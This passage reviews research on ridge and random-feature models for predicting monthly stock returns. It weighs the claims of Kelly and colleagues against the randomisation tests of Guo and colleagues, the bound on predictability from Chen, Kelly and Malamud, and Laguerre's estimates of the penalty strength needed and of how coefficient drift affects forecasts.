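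Guo and colleagues also point out that validation chose the largest penalty in 47.7 per cent of months. This is weaker evidence for zero slopes than it seems, because each choice depended on a single month. The slopes move the forecast above or below the historical average, and the penalty pulls it back towards that average. If the return falls on the other side of the average from the forecast, the largest penalty gives the smallest error and is chosen. Without any signal, this should happen in about half of months, provided the penalty doesn't change the direction of the move. If the move had a correlation of 0.1 with the outcome, which would be a valuable signal in this market, the largest penalty would still be chosen in about 47 per cent of months.

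The chosen models had a median of 2.5 effective degrees of freedom with 12 months of data, 21 with 60 months and 41 with 120. A model with only an intercept has 1, so the typical chosen model did not reduce to a constant in the longer windows.

Guo and colleagues obtained more direct evidence from a block-randomisation test. For each forecast, they replaced the features with a block of the same length from a random point in the sample, but left the returns in place. This preserved the features' persistence but removed their connection to the returns. Over 100 repetitions with 12-month windows, the random blocks usually did better than the real features. The real features' Sharpe ratio of 0.43 ranked at the 33rd percentile, and their alpha relative to the market and the benchmark strategy ranked at the 3rd.

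With 120-month windows, the real features had a higher R² and a higher alpha relative to the market than any of the 100 random versions. But the gain in R² was too small to show at two decimal places, and after controlling for the benchmark strategy, the alpha ranked only at the 74th percentile. If the features contain a signal, these results suggest looking for it with windows of ten years or more.

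### Absent signals and unlearnable ones

Both sides agree that ridge reduces variance. Kelly and colleagues found that more shrinkage tends to raise the Sharpe ratio, especially near the interpolation threshold. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, the heavily penalised model had a lower squared error than the ridgeless one at every parameter ratio. The two sides disagree about whether the penalty helps to uncover a signal in the features or helps only by suppressing the features' influence.

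Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, argue that poor forecasts can hide strong predictability. (Kelly works for the investment firm AQR, and Malamud is a consultant to it.) A ridge forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes, so it inherits their noise. If the squared weights add up to $\hat{\mathcal L}$ on average, this noise alone adds $\hat{\mathcal L}\sigma^2$ to the squared error. A model that finds no signal should then have an R² of about $-\hat{\mathcal L}$, measured against a zero forecast. If its R² is better than that, some signal must have offset the noise. Their lower bound on the true R² is

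$$R_*^2\;\ge\;\frac{R^2+\hat{\mathcal L}}{1+\hat{\mathcal L}} .$$

For example, if $\hat{\mathcal L}=0.30$ and R² is −0.04, the lower bound on the predictable share of variance is 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues apply the method to monthly market returns and conclude that at least 20 per cent of the variance is predictable in principle, although their own forecasts have a negative R². They report that the best existing models reach an R² of 1 to 2 per cent.

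The bound assumes that the noise has the same variance in every month, but stock returns alternate between calm and turbulent periods. Suppose there is no signal, the noise variance is 0.5 in calm months and 1.5 in turbulent ones, and five sixths of the squared weight falls on calm months. With $\hat{\mathcal L}=0.30$, the inherited noise then adds 0.20 to the error instead of 0.30, and the formula gives a true R² of at least 7.7 per cent when the correct value is zero. This is a real concern because Nagel finds that the model gives returns more weight when the predictors are calm. Even if the 20 per cent figure is right, it describes how well someone who knew the true relationship could forecast, and doesn't show that adding features brings a forecaster any closer to that accuracy.

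Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, reports a far smaller figure. Using monthly data for 1930 to 2020, Laguerre estimates the variance of the predictable part at 0.68 per cent of the noise variance, equivalent to a true R² of about 0.7 per cent. The model assumes a positive signal, so the estimate doesn't test whether one exists.

In Laguerre's theory, a random-feature model beats a forecast of zero when the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds a minimum that depends on the penalty strength. In the limit of infinitely many features, this minimum falls to zero as the penalty grows. This is because scaling a forecast by $k < 1$ scales its average profit by $k$ but its average squared position by $k^2$, so a small enough forecast has a lower squared error than a forecast of zero as long as its average profit is positive.

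The random-feature model never beats a forecast of zero, however, if the signal is spread evenly over the infinitely many independent patterns that the features can represent. Kelly and colleagues also assume an even spread, but over the coefficients on the features, which concentrates the signal in the patterns with the most variance. Laguerre's estimate for actual returns lies between these cases, with the signal only mildly concentrated in the high-variance patterns.

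### Relationships that change after training

Coqueret and Laguerre study how a change in the true coefficients between the training and test periods affects error. With independent features of equal variance and a parameter ratio $\gamma$ above 1, the change adds $1/\gamma$ times its squared size to the ridgeless model's error. That is half the squared size at a ratio of 2 and a thousandth at a ratio of 1,000. The added error is small for the largest models because they learn little of the relationship that held in the training period.

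The results for actual returns depend heavily on the period. With the original settings, the timing strategy earned an average of about 4 per cent a month over the full sample, but 0.5 per cent in 1975–1989 and 7 per cent in 2005–2019. Raising the multiplier inside the sines and cosines above 2 made the strategy's returns more similar across periods and pushed the average return towards zero. A larger multiplier makes all months look less similar to one another, so past returns influence the forecast less.

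Laguerre uses the same kind of change to set a minimum penalty. If the relationship stays the same, the model needs a $\lambda$ of at least 0.0013 to beat a zero forecast. This minimum rises to 0.0019 if three quarters of the signal disappears after training, and to 0.14 if 99.99 per cent disappears. (The features are scaled differently here, so these values aren't comparable with the 1,000 above.) The result contradicts the advice to use the ridgeless estimator for stock returns.

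The method beat its benchmark in a trading test from 1990 to 2020, but this may show only that stocks returned more than Treasury bills. Laguerre fitted 600 features to the latest 120 months, set the penalty 20 per cent above the estimated minimum and let the investor divide money between stocks and bills. For an investor with low risk aversion who couldn't borrow or sell short, the strategy earned a risk-adjusted 7.95 per cent a year, compared with 2.63 per cent for a forecast that stocks would return zero. An investor who expects zero from stocks will never prefer them to bills that pay interest, so the benchmark held only bills for three decades. A benchmark based on the historical average return would have tested whether the features added anything.
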